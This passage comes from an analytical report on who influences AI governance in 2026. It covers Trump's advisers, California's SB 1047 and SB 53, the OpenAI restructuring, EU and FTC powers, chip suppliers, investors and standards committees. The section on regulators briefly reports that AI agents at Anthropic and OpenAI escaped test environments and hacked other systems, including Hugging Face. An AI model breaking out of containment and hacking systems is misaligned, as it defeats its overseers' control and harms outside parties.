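Reporters have described two camps in the administration that could change the president's mind. Curi writes that Bessent and Susie Wiles, then the White House chief of staff, worked behind the scenes to encourage some oversight, including the voluntary model reviews. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises Trump on AI, and Michael were wary of new regulation and of anything that might slow development. Hindustan Times' *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI* (2026) reported on 17 September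 that senior officials had met almost daily in recent months to work on possible guardrails. The president was calling the risk a hoax at the time.

The case against regulation suited Trump. Basu (2026), in *I am the Hoax Buster*, points to a race that America is winning, a building boom, a rising stock market and a group of experts telling the president no. Sacks had already called the warnings about AI the work of a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex". Jensen Huang, then chief executive of Nvidia, also thought the risks were overblown. On the day of the hoax posts, Trump phoned Huang during a live interview and told the audience over the speaker that robots would not take over.

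Access to the president was not enough. An unnamed person told the Associated Press that Altman met Trump in Dallas the week before those posts. Few people could get such a meeting. Whatever Altman said there, Trump publicly dismissed the concerns a few days later. Amodei may have provoked the posts, which came two days after he published an essay calling for slower development.

It is harder to say what softened Trump's tone by November. There had been several hacks by AI agents, Bessent and Wiles had been pressing for oversight, and the Republicans lost control of Congress in the midterm elections. Each could explain the change, but the evidence is mostly timing and anonymous sources. Neither Curi nor Basu identifies a conversation or event that changed Trump's mind. Advisers also have a reason to tell journalists they were influential, so even a confident inside account would deserve some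 doubt.

We know more about how quickly influence over a president can disappear. The Information's *White House Moves to Fill ‘Void’ on AI and Cyber Policy* calls Susie Wiles the White House's "undisputed AI wrangler" for the preceding eight months. The Super Intelligence Force was supposed to report to her as well as to Trump. On 6 November, days after the midterms, Trump replaced her as chief of staff with Stephen Miller (LAist, *Trump replaces Susie Wiles with Stephen Miller as chief of staff*, 2026). Anyone who had spent those eight months earning her trust had to start again with Miller, whom *Trump replaces chief of staff Susie Wiles with Stephen Miller* (Pantazi, Caputo and Walker, 2026) describes mainly as a hardliner on Iran and immigration.

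Winning over the president's staff may not be enough either. In mid-November, the White House ordered the Commerce Department to close a loophole that allegedly let Chinese companies use advanced AI chips remotely. Within hours, Trump told reporters that he understood "both sides" and had yet to decide, according to *Nvidia turmoil exposes growing rift inside Trump's White House* (Waldvogel, Cook and Lerman, 2026). Bessent had publicly criticised the Commerce Department for being too soft on chip exports to China, and its head, Howard Lutnick, disagreed with him. A group that persuaded one of them would probably face opposition from the other.

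### One governor and two attorneys general

State officials have made some of the most important government decisions about AI so far. In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the most expensive AI models to write safety plans, be able to shut their models down and hire outside auditors. It would also have let the state's attorney general sue over severe harms. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. The legislature could have overridden the veto with two-thirds of each house, but it had not overridden any governor's veto in more than 40 years, so in practice the decision was Newsom's alone.

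Newsom's main objection was that the bill covered only the largest models, which could give the public a false sense of security when smaller ones might be just as dangerous. He then asked a group of academics for advice. A year to the day after the veto, he signed SB 53, which requires the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents to the state, and protects whistleblowers. SB 53 also focuses on the largest developers, so Newsom's stated objection doesn't explain his change of position very well. The new bill dropped the audits and the shutdown requirement, and it caps fines at $1 million per violation. Anthropic endorsed it. The lower cost to companies was probably a large part of why Newsom signed.

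This suggests that a governor's influence extends beyond signing or vetoing bills. The bill's author, State Senator Scott Wiener, had to write the next bill with Newsom's likely reaction in mind. The campaign for SB 1047 may not have been wasted, since it probably made a milder law look like a reasonable compromise. SB 53 matters well beyond California because most of the leading US companies are based there, although Congress could still override it.

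The attorneys general of Delaware and California had power over OpenAI because it began as a charity registered in Delaware and based in California. State attorneys general are responsible for making sure charities use their assets for their stated purpose. In December 2024, OpenAI proposed a restructuring that would have ended its nonprofit's control over the business. Former employees, academics and charities urged the two attorneys general to step in. In May 2025, after discussions with both offices, OpenAI said the nonprofit would stay in control.

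The attorneys general let the restructuring go ahead in October 2025, with conditions:

- On safety and security questions, the company's directors must consider only OpenAI's mission and ignore shareholders' financial interests.
- A safety committee under the nonprofit can stop the release of a model.
- The committee's chair may not sit on the company's board.
- OpenAI must give the attorneys general notice of significant changes to its governance.

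Their timing was good because part of a very large SoftBank investment depended on OpenAI completing the restructuring by the end of the year. A delay would have been expensive even if OpenAI had eventually won in court.

This example is encouraging for people trying to influence AI, because two attorneys general's offices that few would have listed as key actors changed who controls OpenAI. But the effect of the conditions depends on the nonprofit's directors, who apply them, and almost all of those directors also sat on the company's board at the time. The method is also hard to repeat, since the attorneys general had this power only because OpenAI started as a charity, and Anthropic and Google did not.

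### What regulators can demand

Regulators have fewer powers than a head of government, but they can keep using them after that leader has lost interest. The most important regulators at present are the European Commission and the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC). Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has let the Commission evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the European market and fine their providers (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models*, 2026). The FTC has no AI-specific law to enforce and has to rely on its general power over unfair or deceptive business practices.

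| | European Commission | US Federal Trade Commission |
|---|---|---|
| What it can demand | Documents, access to a model for testing, changes to reduce a risk | Documents and testimony |
| Strongest sanctions | Keeping a model off the EU market; fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Binding orders about how a company behaves, sometimes including deletion of a model |
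| Main limits | Covers only the EU market; exempts some research | Must show deception or substantial harm to consumers; usually can't fine a first offence |

Losing access to the EU market may be a stronger threat to a company than the Commission's fines. For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, a 3% fine is $600 million, or about 0.1% of what investors thought OpenAI was worth in late 2025. Losing market access would probably cost much more. But it would also take a popular product away from European businesses, so the Commission may be reluctant to go that far.

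On 4 December 2026, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents had got out of test environments and hacked other systems. By mid-October, the Commission had reportedly asked both companies how they contained and tested their models, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks* (2026). Some lawyers argue that the EU AI Act's research exemption covers such tests. If they are right, the Commission has less power over unreleased models, such as one of the two that broke into Hugging Face.

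In the United States, the FTC confirmed in October that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law. The agency had reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). Later that month, it demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives. Anthropic said the investigation could bring significant costs and changes to how it designs its models, according to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026). A company may therefore change its behaviour before a regulator has proved a violation.

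The FTC can be severe when it does prove a case. In 2021, for example, it made the photo app company Everalbum delete face recognition models built using customers' photos. But consumer protection law fits some dangers better than others. The FTC may have a good case for deception if a company says its model is safe and hides evidence that it isn't. If the company openly admits that a model is dangerous, the FTC would have to argue that releasing it is unfair to consumers, which is harder. The agency's independence is also in doubt, since its chairman sits on a task force that reports to a president who opposes robust regulation.

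### Where the view is weakest

Companies get more of a president's limited time than almost anyone else. Trump said that the Super Intelligence Force would consult consumers, public interest groups and religious organisations as well as AI companies. Kupor told Axios that he would start by asking the energy, manufacturing, security and financial industries for their views, and that the group would stay in close touch with AI companies. An AI company can call every week and offer to demonstrate its next model, while a small charity might get one meeting.

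Officials also depend on the companies to understand what they are regulating. Government reviewers can test a model before release only if the company gives them access. Kupor argued that the worst thing officials could do was write rules based on a "static set of knowledge". He and others in the administration wanted outside audits and reports to company boards instead, because they thought securities law would punish companies that misled investors. The concern that rules date quickly is reasonable, but this approach leaves much of the checking to the companies and the auditors they hire. It is also what one would expect from Kupor, who was previously managing partner at Andreessen Horowitz, the venture capital firm that helped launch Leading the Future.

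The events of September 2026 are evidence against the view that companies are in charge and governments carry out their wishes. The heads of three leading AI companies asked for more oversight, and the president refused and mocked them for it. Huang and Sacks also opposed more oversight, so one part of the industry may have defeated another, but in either case the companies that build the models couldn't get the rules they asked for.

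Governments also struggle to keep up with AI. Few of the experts in the Council on Foreign Relations' 2026 survey expected domestic institutions to do so. The European Commission got enforcement powers over general-purpose models more than five years after it proposed the AI Act. Slow lawmaking gives people outside government years to take part, but when an agency already has the authority to act, as the Commerce Department did in June, outsiders have little time to advise on how to use it.

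## The view that investors and chip suppliers decide

Frontier AI companies need other people's money to pay for much of their computing power, so they have to care what their lenders, shareholders and chip suppliers want. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that when Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026, it had committed to spend roughly $900 billion over many years, nearly all of it on computing power and infrastructure. About $70.7 billion of that falls due in the year after September 2026.

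People who think investors and suppliers have the most influence point out that governments rely on them too. The US government limits what Chinese companies can train mainly by restricting what firms such as Nvidia may sell. A single supplier can also affect every frontier AI company at once. If TSMC, the Taiwanese firm that manufactures most of the world's advanced chips, required safety tests for every large model trained on its chips, the requirement could in principle apply to companies in countries that have never agreed on an AI treaty.

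### From dependence to influence

A supplier has influence over an AI company that depends on it only if four conditions hold. The company cannot do without the input, few other firms sell it, switching suppliers would take long enough to harm the company, and the supplier is willing to refuse a sale or can make the company think it might. Electricity meets the first condition but not the second, because a company can build its next data centre elsewhere or generate its own power with gas turbines.

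Willingness to refuse matters as much as the rest. Suppose a chipmaker threatens to stop deliveries unless an AI company delays a risky model. The delay would cost the company $5 billion, and losing the chips would cost it $50 billion. If p is the chance that the chipmaker would carry out the threat, the company saves money by complying when

**p > $5 billion ÷ $50 billion = 10%**

If a company depends heavily on a chipmaker, even a doubtful threat can therefore be effective. But if the company is sure the chipmaker would never give up the sale, p is zero and the threat has no effect, however badly the company needs the chips.

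Suppliers also differ in how quickly they can act. A cloud company, which rents out computing power from its own data centres, can cut off a customer almost at once. In January 2021, Amazon stopped hosting the social network Parler with about a day's notice, and the site stayed offline for about five weeks. A chipmaker can't take back chips it has sold, so it mostly controls how fast a customer grows.

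That is still a lot of control, because the computing power in use is growing so quickly. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (October 2026) that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. A company whose capacity had been growing 2.5-fold a year would, after a year of buying nothing, have 40% as much as a competitor that kept buying. Newer chips are especially good at running AI agents. In *Agentic inference capacity grew 4.6× in a year* (November 2026), Epoch AI estimated that the world's capacity to run agents had risen 4.6 times in the year to mid-2026. On that measure, the company would have 22% as much as its competitor, though Epoch AI expects this growth to slow.

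### The chain from ASML to the cloud

Sastry, Heim, Belfield and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, explained why hardware might be a good place to control AI. Large-scale training is hard to hide because it takes thousands of specialised chips and a great deal of electricity. Keeping a physical chip from a buyer is much easier than stopping people from copying data, algorithms or trained models. Computing power is also easy to measure, and a few firms dominate several stages of the supply chain. Sastry and colleagues thought governments could use these facts to see who was developing advanced AI and to influence which systems they built. They also warned that badly designed controls could threaten privacy and concentrate power.

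The table gives approximate market shares for 2025.

| Stage | Leading firms | Share | Alternatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines that print the finest chip patterns | ASML (Netherlands) | 100% | None on the market |
| Manufacturing the most advanced chips | TSMC (Taiwan) | About 90% | Samsung, Intel |
| Designing AI chips for sale to others | Nvidia (US) | Over 80% | AMD, Google |
| Cloud computing of all kinds | Amazon, Microsoft, Google | About 30%, 20% and 13% | Oracle, CoreWeave, a company's own data centres |

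ASML sells its machines to TSMC, which makes chips for Nvidia. Cloud companies put Nvidia's chips in data centres and rent them out to AI companies. Nvidia is the best-known of these firms, but TSMC is probably harder to avoid. Anthropic, for example, uses chips designed by Nvidia, Amazon and Google, so it could keep operating if any one of them refused to supply it, but TSMC manufactures all three kinds.

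A supplier further up the chain is harder to avoid, but its power takes effect more slowly and is less precise. If ASML stopped selling machines, TSMC would keep making chips with the machines it already has. ASML's machines also make chips for phones and laptops, so stopping their sale would be a poor way to delay one dangerous model. A cloud company is much better placed to do that, because it knows who its customer is and can switch off a particular cluster of chips.

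The clearest test of TSMC's power came in 2020, when the US government barred chipmakers that used American technology from making chips for the Chinese company Huawei without a licence. TSMC stopped taking Huawei's orders, although Huawei had provided about 14% of TSMC's revenue the year before. Huawei's revenue fell by almost 29% in 2021, partly because it had also sold its cheaper phone brand. Huawei did not release a new phone with an advanced chip made in China until August 2023. The chokepoint worked for about three years, but the US government, rather than TSMC, chose to use it. ASML has likewise never sold its most advanced machines to China, because the Dutch government, under American pressure, refused it a licence.

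### Chip exports in late 2026

The United States first broadly restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. In April 2025, President Trump's administration blocked sales of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with the earlier rules. It reversed that decision in July, days after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, met Trump. In December, Trump said Nvidia could sell China the more powerful H200 if the US government got 25% of the proceeds.

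On 16 November 2026, the Commerce Department tightened the rules. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, describes the main changes:

- Sellers need new licences to ship advanced AI chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, where the department saw a higher risk that buyers would pass them on.
- The department added restrictions on shipments to data centres in the more than 20 countries under US arms embargoes, including China.
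- Sellers and data centres must check whether anyone in those countries owns or controls their customers, even indirectly.
- Companies with sales already under way have 90 days to get the new licences.

CBS News' *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access* (2026) reported that the Commerce Department was trying to close the loophole that let Chinese companies use AI chips remotely. EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026) reported that the rule took effect on 19 November, although Trump had said he was still undecided.

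The rule came four days after Huang resigned, and the scandal surrounding him may seem to explain it. He had resigned after reports of affairs with a subordinate and with a Chinese businesswoman whom US authorities suspected of spying. Johnson writes that the businesswoman had reportedly helped arrange $12 billion of deals between Nvidia and her company, Megaspeed, and that some of the chips may have gone to China. Political Wire's *Commerce Moves to Crack Down On Chip Exports* (2026) quotes the Wall Street Journal calling the rule the latest sign that the affair was influencing policy.

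But the Journal also called the 132-page rule "long-awaited", so officials had probably written most of it before Huang resigned. The scandal more likely explains the timing, because Huang had been the industry's most effective advocate with Trump and siding with Nvidia had suddenly become embarrassing. If so, the people who had already argued for the rule and drafted it deserve much of the credit, though they couldn't have predicted when the president would let it through. Outsiders who hadn't got involved by then had missed their chance, because the department used an emergency procedure that let it skip public comment.

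### Conditions on money

Investors usually have the most power just before they pay. They can ask for a seat on the board, a veto over major deals or a change in how the company works, and a company that needs the money quickly may agree. After they pay, they have to rely on the rights in their contract.

SoftBank, a Japanese investment group, used its funding to press OpenAI to restructure. In March 2025, it agreed to lead a funding round of up to $40 billion, but the round could shrink to $20 billion if OpenAI hadn't restructured by the end of the year. Investors wanted ordinary shares instead of the capped profits OpenAI had offered. OpenAI finished the restructuring in October. It had already wanted to restructure, so SoftBank's deadline probably affected how fast it did so more than whether it did. The attorneys general of Delaware and California also obtained safety conditions that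 SoftBank hadn't asked for, and SoftBank still paid in full.

Even a very large investor may not get a vote on the board. Microsoft got only a non-voting seat at OpenAI after the board crisis of November 2023. It gave up the seat in July 2024, while competition regulators were examining the partnership.

In autumn 2026, many investors refused OpenAI's terms, objecting to the valuation and to how much cash the company needed. In September, OpenAI sought $30 billion at a valuation of $1.4 trillion or more. By late October, it had lowered the valuation to $1.25 trillion, with investors from the United Arab Emirates and the investment firm Coatue leading the round, according to *OpenAI funding round valuation cut to $1.25tn as UAE and Coatue lead* (Dina, 2026). *OpenAI Struggles to Close $20 Billion Funding Round as Investors Balk* (Faisal, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that OpenAI also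 cut the amount it was seeking to at most $20 billion, and had secured about $11 billion by the start of December.

This is good evidence that investors can constrain a frontier AI company. If OpenAI has $10 billion less to spend on computing power, it may well develop AI more slowly. But investors who think a company spends too much could just as easily ask it to cut its safety research as its training runs.

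### What a share buys

Anthropic's shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, at an offer price of $83. OpenAI filed for a listing in June but now expects one in the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026). Anyone with a brokerage account can now own part of Anthropic, but owning shares in an AI company often gives investors little say in how it is run.

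| Company | Listed | Who controls the votes |
|---|---|---|
| Alphabet (owns Google DeepMind) | Yes | Its two founders have about 51% |
| Meta | Yes | Its founder has about 61% |
| Microsoft, Amazon | Yes | Nobody has a majority; each share has one vote |
| Anthropic | Yes | Seven founders have 50.1% of the general vote; a separate trust elects most directors |
| OpenAI | No | A nonprofit appoints the directors |

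Shareholders in a listed company can usually propose resolutions at its annual meeting. These are normally advisory, so management can ignore them even if a majority votes in favour. In 2024, proposals for reports on misinformation from generative AI received about 17% of the votes at Meta and 18% at Alphabet. Mark Zuckerberg controlled about 61% of Meta's votes, so the 17% was at least two-fifths of everyone else's votes. The equivalent figure at Alphabet was more than a third.

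Founders' extra votes don't fully explain these defeats. Microsoft has no founder with extra votes, and a similar proposal there got about 21% of the vote in December 2023. Microsoft published its first report on how it builds AI responsibly five months later, but it had already promised the White House one in July 2023, before the vote.

Anthropic's charter gives its seven founders control through a single special share, which they hold jointly and which carries 50.1% of the general vote but no claim on profits, as Zinner explains. Dario Amodei owned only about 2% of the company before the listing, according to *Anthropic plans supervoting shares for its founders* (Dina, 2026). Huang owned more of Nvidia, about 3.61%, but had no extra votes. *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns in big blow to AI boom* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) reports that Nvidia's board met to consider removing him, and he was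 gone the next day.

Anthropic's founders don't have complete control either, because the general vote elects only three of the seven directors. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members are meant to have no financial interest in Anthropic, elects the other four. The trust has places for five trustees, one of which was vacant when Anthropic published its prospectus. Each trustee is therefore more likely to be a key actor than most shareholders with billions of dollars at stake. Trustees serve renewable one-year terms and choose their own successors. Nobody can buy a seat, but the trustees might listen to a good suggestion about whom to appoint.

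Listing does give small shareholders one new power, the ability to sue over how Anthropic's directors balance competing interests. Anthropic is a Delaware public benefit corporation, so its directors have to balance shareholders' profits against the interests of people the company affects and its stated public purpose. Delaware law normally requires shareholders to hold 2% of the shares to sue over that balance, but at a listed company $2 million worth is enough. *Anthropic goes public* (Vonk, 2026) cites a press estimate that Anthropic was worth roughly $1.5 trillion at its offer price, so 2% would have cost about $30 billion. Such a lawsuit would probably fail, because courts usually defer to directors who are well informed and have no conflict of interest, but it could still embarrass the company or bring documents to light.

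Listing may also make it harder for a company to put safety first. Altman told Fortune in September that it would be an "ill-advised moment" for OpenAI to go public, because the company needed to make decisions that were not obviously in its shareholders' interest. That may have been his reason, but Ma (2026), in *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*, notes that OpenAI was already leaning towards a delay in June, after SpaceX's shares jumped and then tumbled following its listing.

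### The campaign at ExxonMobil

Engine No. 1, a small investment fund, is the best example of how cheaply shareholders can change a board. In 2021, it owned about 0.02% of the oil company ExxonMobil, a stake worth about $40 million. It nominated four candidates, arguing that the company had wasted money and had no credible plan for a world that used less oil. Three won seats on the twelve-member board. Engine No. 1 spent about $12.5 million on the campaign, and ExxonMobil said it would spend at least $35 million more than usual on its annual meeting.

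The same 0.02% of Anthropic would cost about $300 million at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, and 1% would cost $15 billion. At OpenAI's target valuation, 0.02% would cost $250 million, if OpenAI agreed to sell it. But Engine No. 1 won by persuading much larger shareholders, including BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, to back some of its candidates. A fund that could do the same at an AI company might need only a small holding, so the cost of the campaign is a better guide to what influence would cost than the price of the stake.

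Persuading other investors wouldn't be enough at Anthropic, Alphabet or Meta, where the founders could outvote everyone else. It could work at Microsoft, Amazon or Nvidia, but investors there would need a reason to vote against management. ExxonMobil had lost $22 billion in 2020 and had trailed its competitors for years, so Engine No. 1 could promise ExxonMobil's shareholders more money. Someone asking Nvidia to sell fewer chips would be asking its shareholders to accept less money. Large fund managers have also become less sympathetic to campaigns with social aims. In 2024, Vanguard's funds supported none of the environmental and social proposals they voted on at US companies.

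Winning seats also didn't change ExxonMobil's business much. In 2023, the company agreed to buy Pioneer, a large shale oil producer, for about $60 billion. The new directors may have improved how ExxonMobil spent its money, which was part of what Engine No. 1 wanted, but anyone who hoped they would make it produce less oil was disappointed.

### Insurers

Insurers can also set conditions. An insurer that would have to pay for damage done by an AI agent has good reason to ask how the company tests and monitors it, and to charge more if the answer is poor. This could help with ordinary accidents, especially if a law or a large customer required AI companies to be insured.

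For now, insurers mostly seem to want to cover less AI risk. In late 2025, several large US insurers asked regulators to let them exclude AI-related claims from some policies. The cover is also small for companies as large as the leading AI developers. OpenAI reportedly had up to $300 million of cover for new AI risks in 2025, the same year Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a single copyright case. Anthropic kept about $117 billion from its listing and the private share sale alongside it, so it could pay for most accidents itself. Insurance is least useful against the worst dangers, because no insurer could pay for a global catastrophe.

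### Why suppliers seldom refuse

The best objection to this view is that chip suppliers make money when AI companies grow. A supplier that refused to sell chips to an AI company would lose the sale and often much more, because many suppliers now own part of their customers. When Anthropic went public, Nvidia, TSMC, Google, Microsoft, AMD, Broadcom and Micron together bought about $26 billion of its shares in a private sale (Anthropic, 2026). The seven firms may have accepted shares with no vote on general matters to avoid trouble with competition regulators, but their choice also suggests that they were more interested in Anthropic's growth than in controlling it.

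Their contracts with Anthropic create similar incentives. AMD had agreed to buy up to $5 billion of Anthropic's shares in stages, as Anthropic received AMD's chips and put them to use. The funding is conditional, but the condition rewards Anthropic for using more chips. Broadcom supplies Anthropic with equipment, offers to lend it money to help pay for that equipment, and bought about $1 billion of its shares. If Broadcom stopped supplying Anthropic, it could damage its own sales, loans and investment. Zinner points out that having rights under these contracts doesn't show that any supplier has used them to pressure Anthropic.

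Nvidia is even more deeply involved. *Jensen out* (Fried, Mills and Curi, 2026) describes its chips, investments and financial guarantees as sustaining a network of companies worth trillions of dollars. A supplier this powerful also has to worry about competition law, and the US Justice Department is already investigating Nvidia. If Nvidia refused to sell chips to a company because of that company's safety policy, the company could complain that Nvidia was abusing its dominance.

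For these reasons, p is probably close to zero for an outside group trying to persuade a chip supplier to act alone, though S may be enormous if TSMC or Nvidia cut off a reckless AI company. It may be more realistic to ask for things that help suppliers keep selling. In December 2025, when members of Congress wanted to require tracking of exported chips, Nvidia said it was developing optional software that would let data centre operators check where their chips were. Nvidia had a commercial reason to do this, since reliable tracking would weaken the argument for banning the sales.

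## The view that standard-setters and government buyers are the best value

Standard-setting bodies and government buyers have less influence over AI than TSMC does, but changing what they do may cost much less. Δp in the basic ratio may also be larger, because few people take part and a well-informed engineer can win an argument about technical wording against a much richer opponent.

Other people then reuse that wording. California's SB 53, for example, requires the largest AI developers to explain how they incorporate national and international standards into their safety frameworks. That includes standards written after the law passed, so anyone who helps write them affects what companies have to explain in California, without having to lobby anyone there. A contract clause can spread in a similar way, from one government department to others and to the companies that supply them.

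### Quiet politics

Pepper Culpepper's book *Quiet Politics and Business Power*, the best-known research on decisions that few voters notice, examines rules on corporate takeovers and executive pay in several rich countries. Its main finding, given in the closing chapter, *Business Power and Democratic Politics* (Culpepper 2012), is that the more the public cares about an issue, the less influence managers have over its rules. Voters rarely cared about takeover rules, so politicians mostly left them to managers, but executive pay made voters angry, and managers had a harder time getting the rules they wanted. Culpepper attributes managers' influence to their superior lobbying capacity and to legislators' deference, and thinks campaign donations matter much less.

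Few political processes get less public attention than a standards committee, so a campaign group's usual threat, that voters will punish the decision maker, doesn't work there. AI companies can also afford to send more experts than anyone else can. But if expertise matters more than donations, a small nonprofit that can't match Leading the Future's election spending can still compete by employing someone who knows as much about testing models as a company's delegate does.

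Groups other than businesses have used quiet politics, though often as partners of business. *Quiet politics, trade unions and the political elite network* (Ibsen et al.) describes Danish unions that worked in alliance with employers and had to choose between that alliance's goals and those of workers in general. An AI safety group might face a similar choice. It could probably get companies to accept clearer incident reports, but a limit on what they may build would be much harder to win.

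Outsiders can also try to make a quiet issue noisy. *Quiet politics* (2011), a summary of Culpepper's argument, gives the example of accounting firms' conflicts of interest, which few people cared about until the energy company Enron collapsed. Morgan and Ibsen argue in *Quiet Politics and the Power of Business* (2021) that no issue is naturally quiet, because people make it more or less prominent. Outsiders can therefore threaten to publicize an issue, but carrying out the threat is risky. Once an issue is in the headlines, politicians take it over, and the technical experts who had some influence on the committee may lose that influence. AI in general is now a noisy issue, but most of its technical rules get little public attention. In *Quiet Politics in Tumultuous Times* (2021), Culpepper thought quiet politics seemed "alive and well" even after a decade of populism.

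### How a European standard becomes almost law

The EU's AI Act puts most of its requirements on "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or form part of a medical device. It requires these systems to be accurate and robust and to have a risk management process, but leaves most of the detail to standards. A standard goes through five steps:

1. **Request.** In May 2023, the European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, two of Europe's three official standards organisations, for standards on ten subjects, including risk management, data quality and human oversight. It wanted them by April 2025.
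2. **Drafting.** CEN and CENELEC gave the work to a joint committee, JTC 21, whose secretariat is at the Danish standards body, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial Intelligence*. National standards bodies send delegations to the committee and nominate experts to its working groups. The committee can also adopt an existing international standard.
3. **Consensus.** The experts revise the draft until no important group maintains a serious objection. They don't need unanimity.
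4. **Public enquiry.** Anyone in a member country can comment on the draft, even if they don't belong to their national standards body, as ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) explains. The national bodies vote, and the votes of larger countries count for more.
5. **Publication.** If the Commission is satisfied, it lists the standard in the EU's Official Journal.

A company that follows a listed standard gets a "presumption of conformity", which means authorities must assume that its system meets the legal requirements the standard covers unless they can show otherwise. Companies may comply in another way, but then they have to prove that their method is good enough. Most will probably follow the standard, so the committee's wording matters almost as much as the law's.

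The consensus rule helps a lone expert with a good objection, because the committee has to address the objection and can't just outvote it. It helps a company's expert just as much, because a delegate who wants a weak standard can object to each strong sentence until the others settle for a vaguer one.

These standards matter less to someone mainly worried about frontier models, because the Commission's request covered high-risk uses. For general-purpose models, companies can show that they comply by following a separate code of practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. Thirteen independent chairs and vice-chairs drafted it, with comments from about 1,000 participants. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, and Meta refused. Those thirteen people probably had more influence over frontier AI companies than all of JTC 21, and they held the job for less than a year.

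### Who sits on the committee, and what a seat costs

Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, counted 143 members of JTC 21 for its report *Bias baked in* (2025). It found that 55% (about 79 people) represented companies or consultancies, according to *Big tech too influential over AI standards, warns report* (Kroet, 2025). Only about 9% represented civil society.

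The imbalance is probably real, but the exact figures are uncertain. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) says that JTC 21 has more than 300 experts from over 20 countries, so the Observatory may have counted fewer than half of them. A small consultancy may also disagree with Microsoft. But a multinational can nominate people through its offices in several countries, so counting its experts in one delegation would understate its presence.

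Outsiders can't easily check, because the Observatory could find no public list of participants or minutes of meetings. The European Commission replied in its *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) that transparency was a key principle of standard-setting and part of a code of conduct participants must respect. The Observatory then complained to the European Ombudsman, who opened an inquiry into how the Commission ensures transparency and inclusiveness in this work. The Ombudsman can criticise the Commission but can't order it to change anything.

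Fees for taking part in standard-setting are low. Germany's standards body, DIN, normally charges participants somewhat over €1,000 a year. The British body, which still belongs to CEN and CENELEC, charges committee members nothing, and French rules exempt unions, consumer groups and small companies. The EU also pays some organisations to take part without a vote. These represent workers, consumers, environmental groups and small businesses, and include the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC).

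Time costs far more than fees and travel. Someone who gives the committee one day a week for three years spends about 140 working days on it. If their time is worth $650 a day, that comes to $91,000, and fees and travel might bring the total to $100,000. Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI, which came with a board seat, was 300 times as large. A seat on the committee would be equally good value if it did one three-hundredth as much good as the grant.

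Small groups can get seats on standards committees. SaferAI, a French nonprofit, has staff who help draft the European standard on risk management. But getting a seat is much easier than showing that it changed the text. Because of the committee's secrecy, outsiders can't compare what an expert proposed with what the committee accepted, so Δp is largely guesswork.

Some questions before the committee are also not technical. An engineer can explain how to measure whether a hiring system rejects more women than men, but deciding how large a difference is acceptable takes more than expertise in testing. The Observatory objects that the AI Act leaves such decisions about fundamental rights to private bodies. The objection is reasonable on democratic grounds, but this arrangement also gives whoever takes part influence over more than technical details.

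### A late standard and a postponed law

The committee missed the April 2025 deadline. In October, CEN and CENELEC adopted emergency measures to speed up the work, including letting some standards skip a final vote. They aimed to have the main standards ready by the end of 2026. ETUC reported that by December, JTC 21 had a new calendar that strictly limited the time for resolving comments.

The AI Act's main high-risk duties were due to apply on 2 August 2026. Kilian, Jäck and Ebel (2025) estimated that companies needed at least 12 months to put the standards into practice. They have some interest in the answer, since Kilian runs an AI testing company and sits on the board of the German AI industry's association. But if they are right, the standards had to be ready by August 2025, and the committee could not have met that date.

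In November 2025, the Commission proposed to delay the high-risk duties as part of its Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital laws. The original proposal tied the start of the duties to the availability of standards, but the European Parliament and the member states' governments preferred fixed dates. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the old deadline, and moved the duties to 2 December 2027 for most high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). If the committee meets its new target, companies will have about the year that Kilian and colleagues said they needed.

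Late standards were only one cause of the delay. Dozens of European companies had asked for a two-year pause, the US government disliked the AI Act, and the Commission wanted to cut red tape to help European businesses compete. But politicians who already wanted a delay could cite the missing standards as a practical reason that was hard to dispute. Nobody has shown that any company stalled the committee on purpose, but a company that wanted the delay would have benefited from slow progress. An outside expert who helped the committee finish sooner might have done more for the Act than one who got stronger wording into a standard.

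### What NIST, ISO/IEC and the OECD have changed

In January 2023, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide to finding, measuring and managing the risks of an AI system. NIST took comments from anyone, and more than 240 organisations contributed. Several states have given the framework some legal force. Since January 2026, for example, a Texas law has protected some companies that discover their own violations, if they substantially follow NIST's guidance on generative AI or a similar framework. Such laws make the framework useful to companies' lawyers, but there is little evidence that it has made any frontier model safer.

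NIST is also less independent than a committee of volunteers. In July 2025, the Trump administration told it to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from the framework. One instruction from the White House could undo months of an expert's work on the passage about misinformation.

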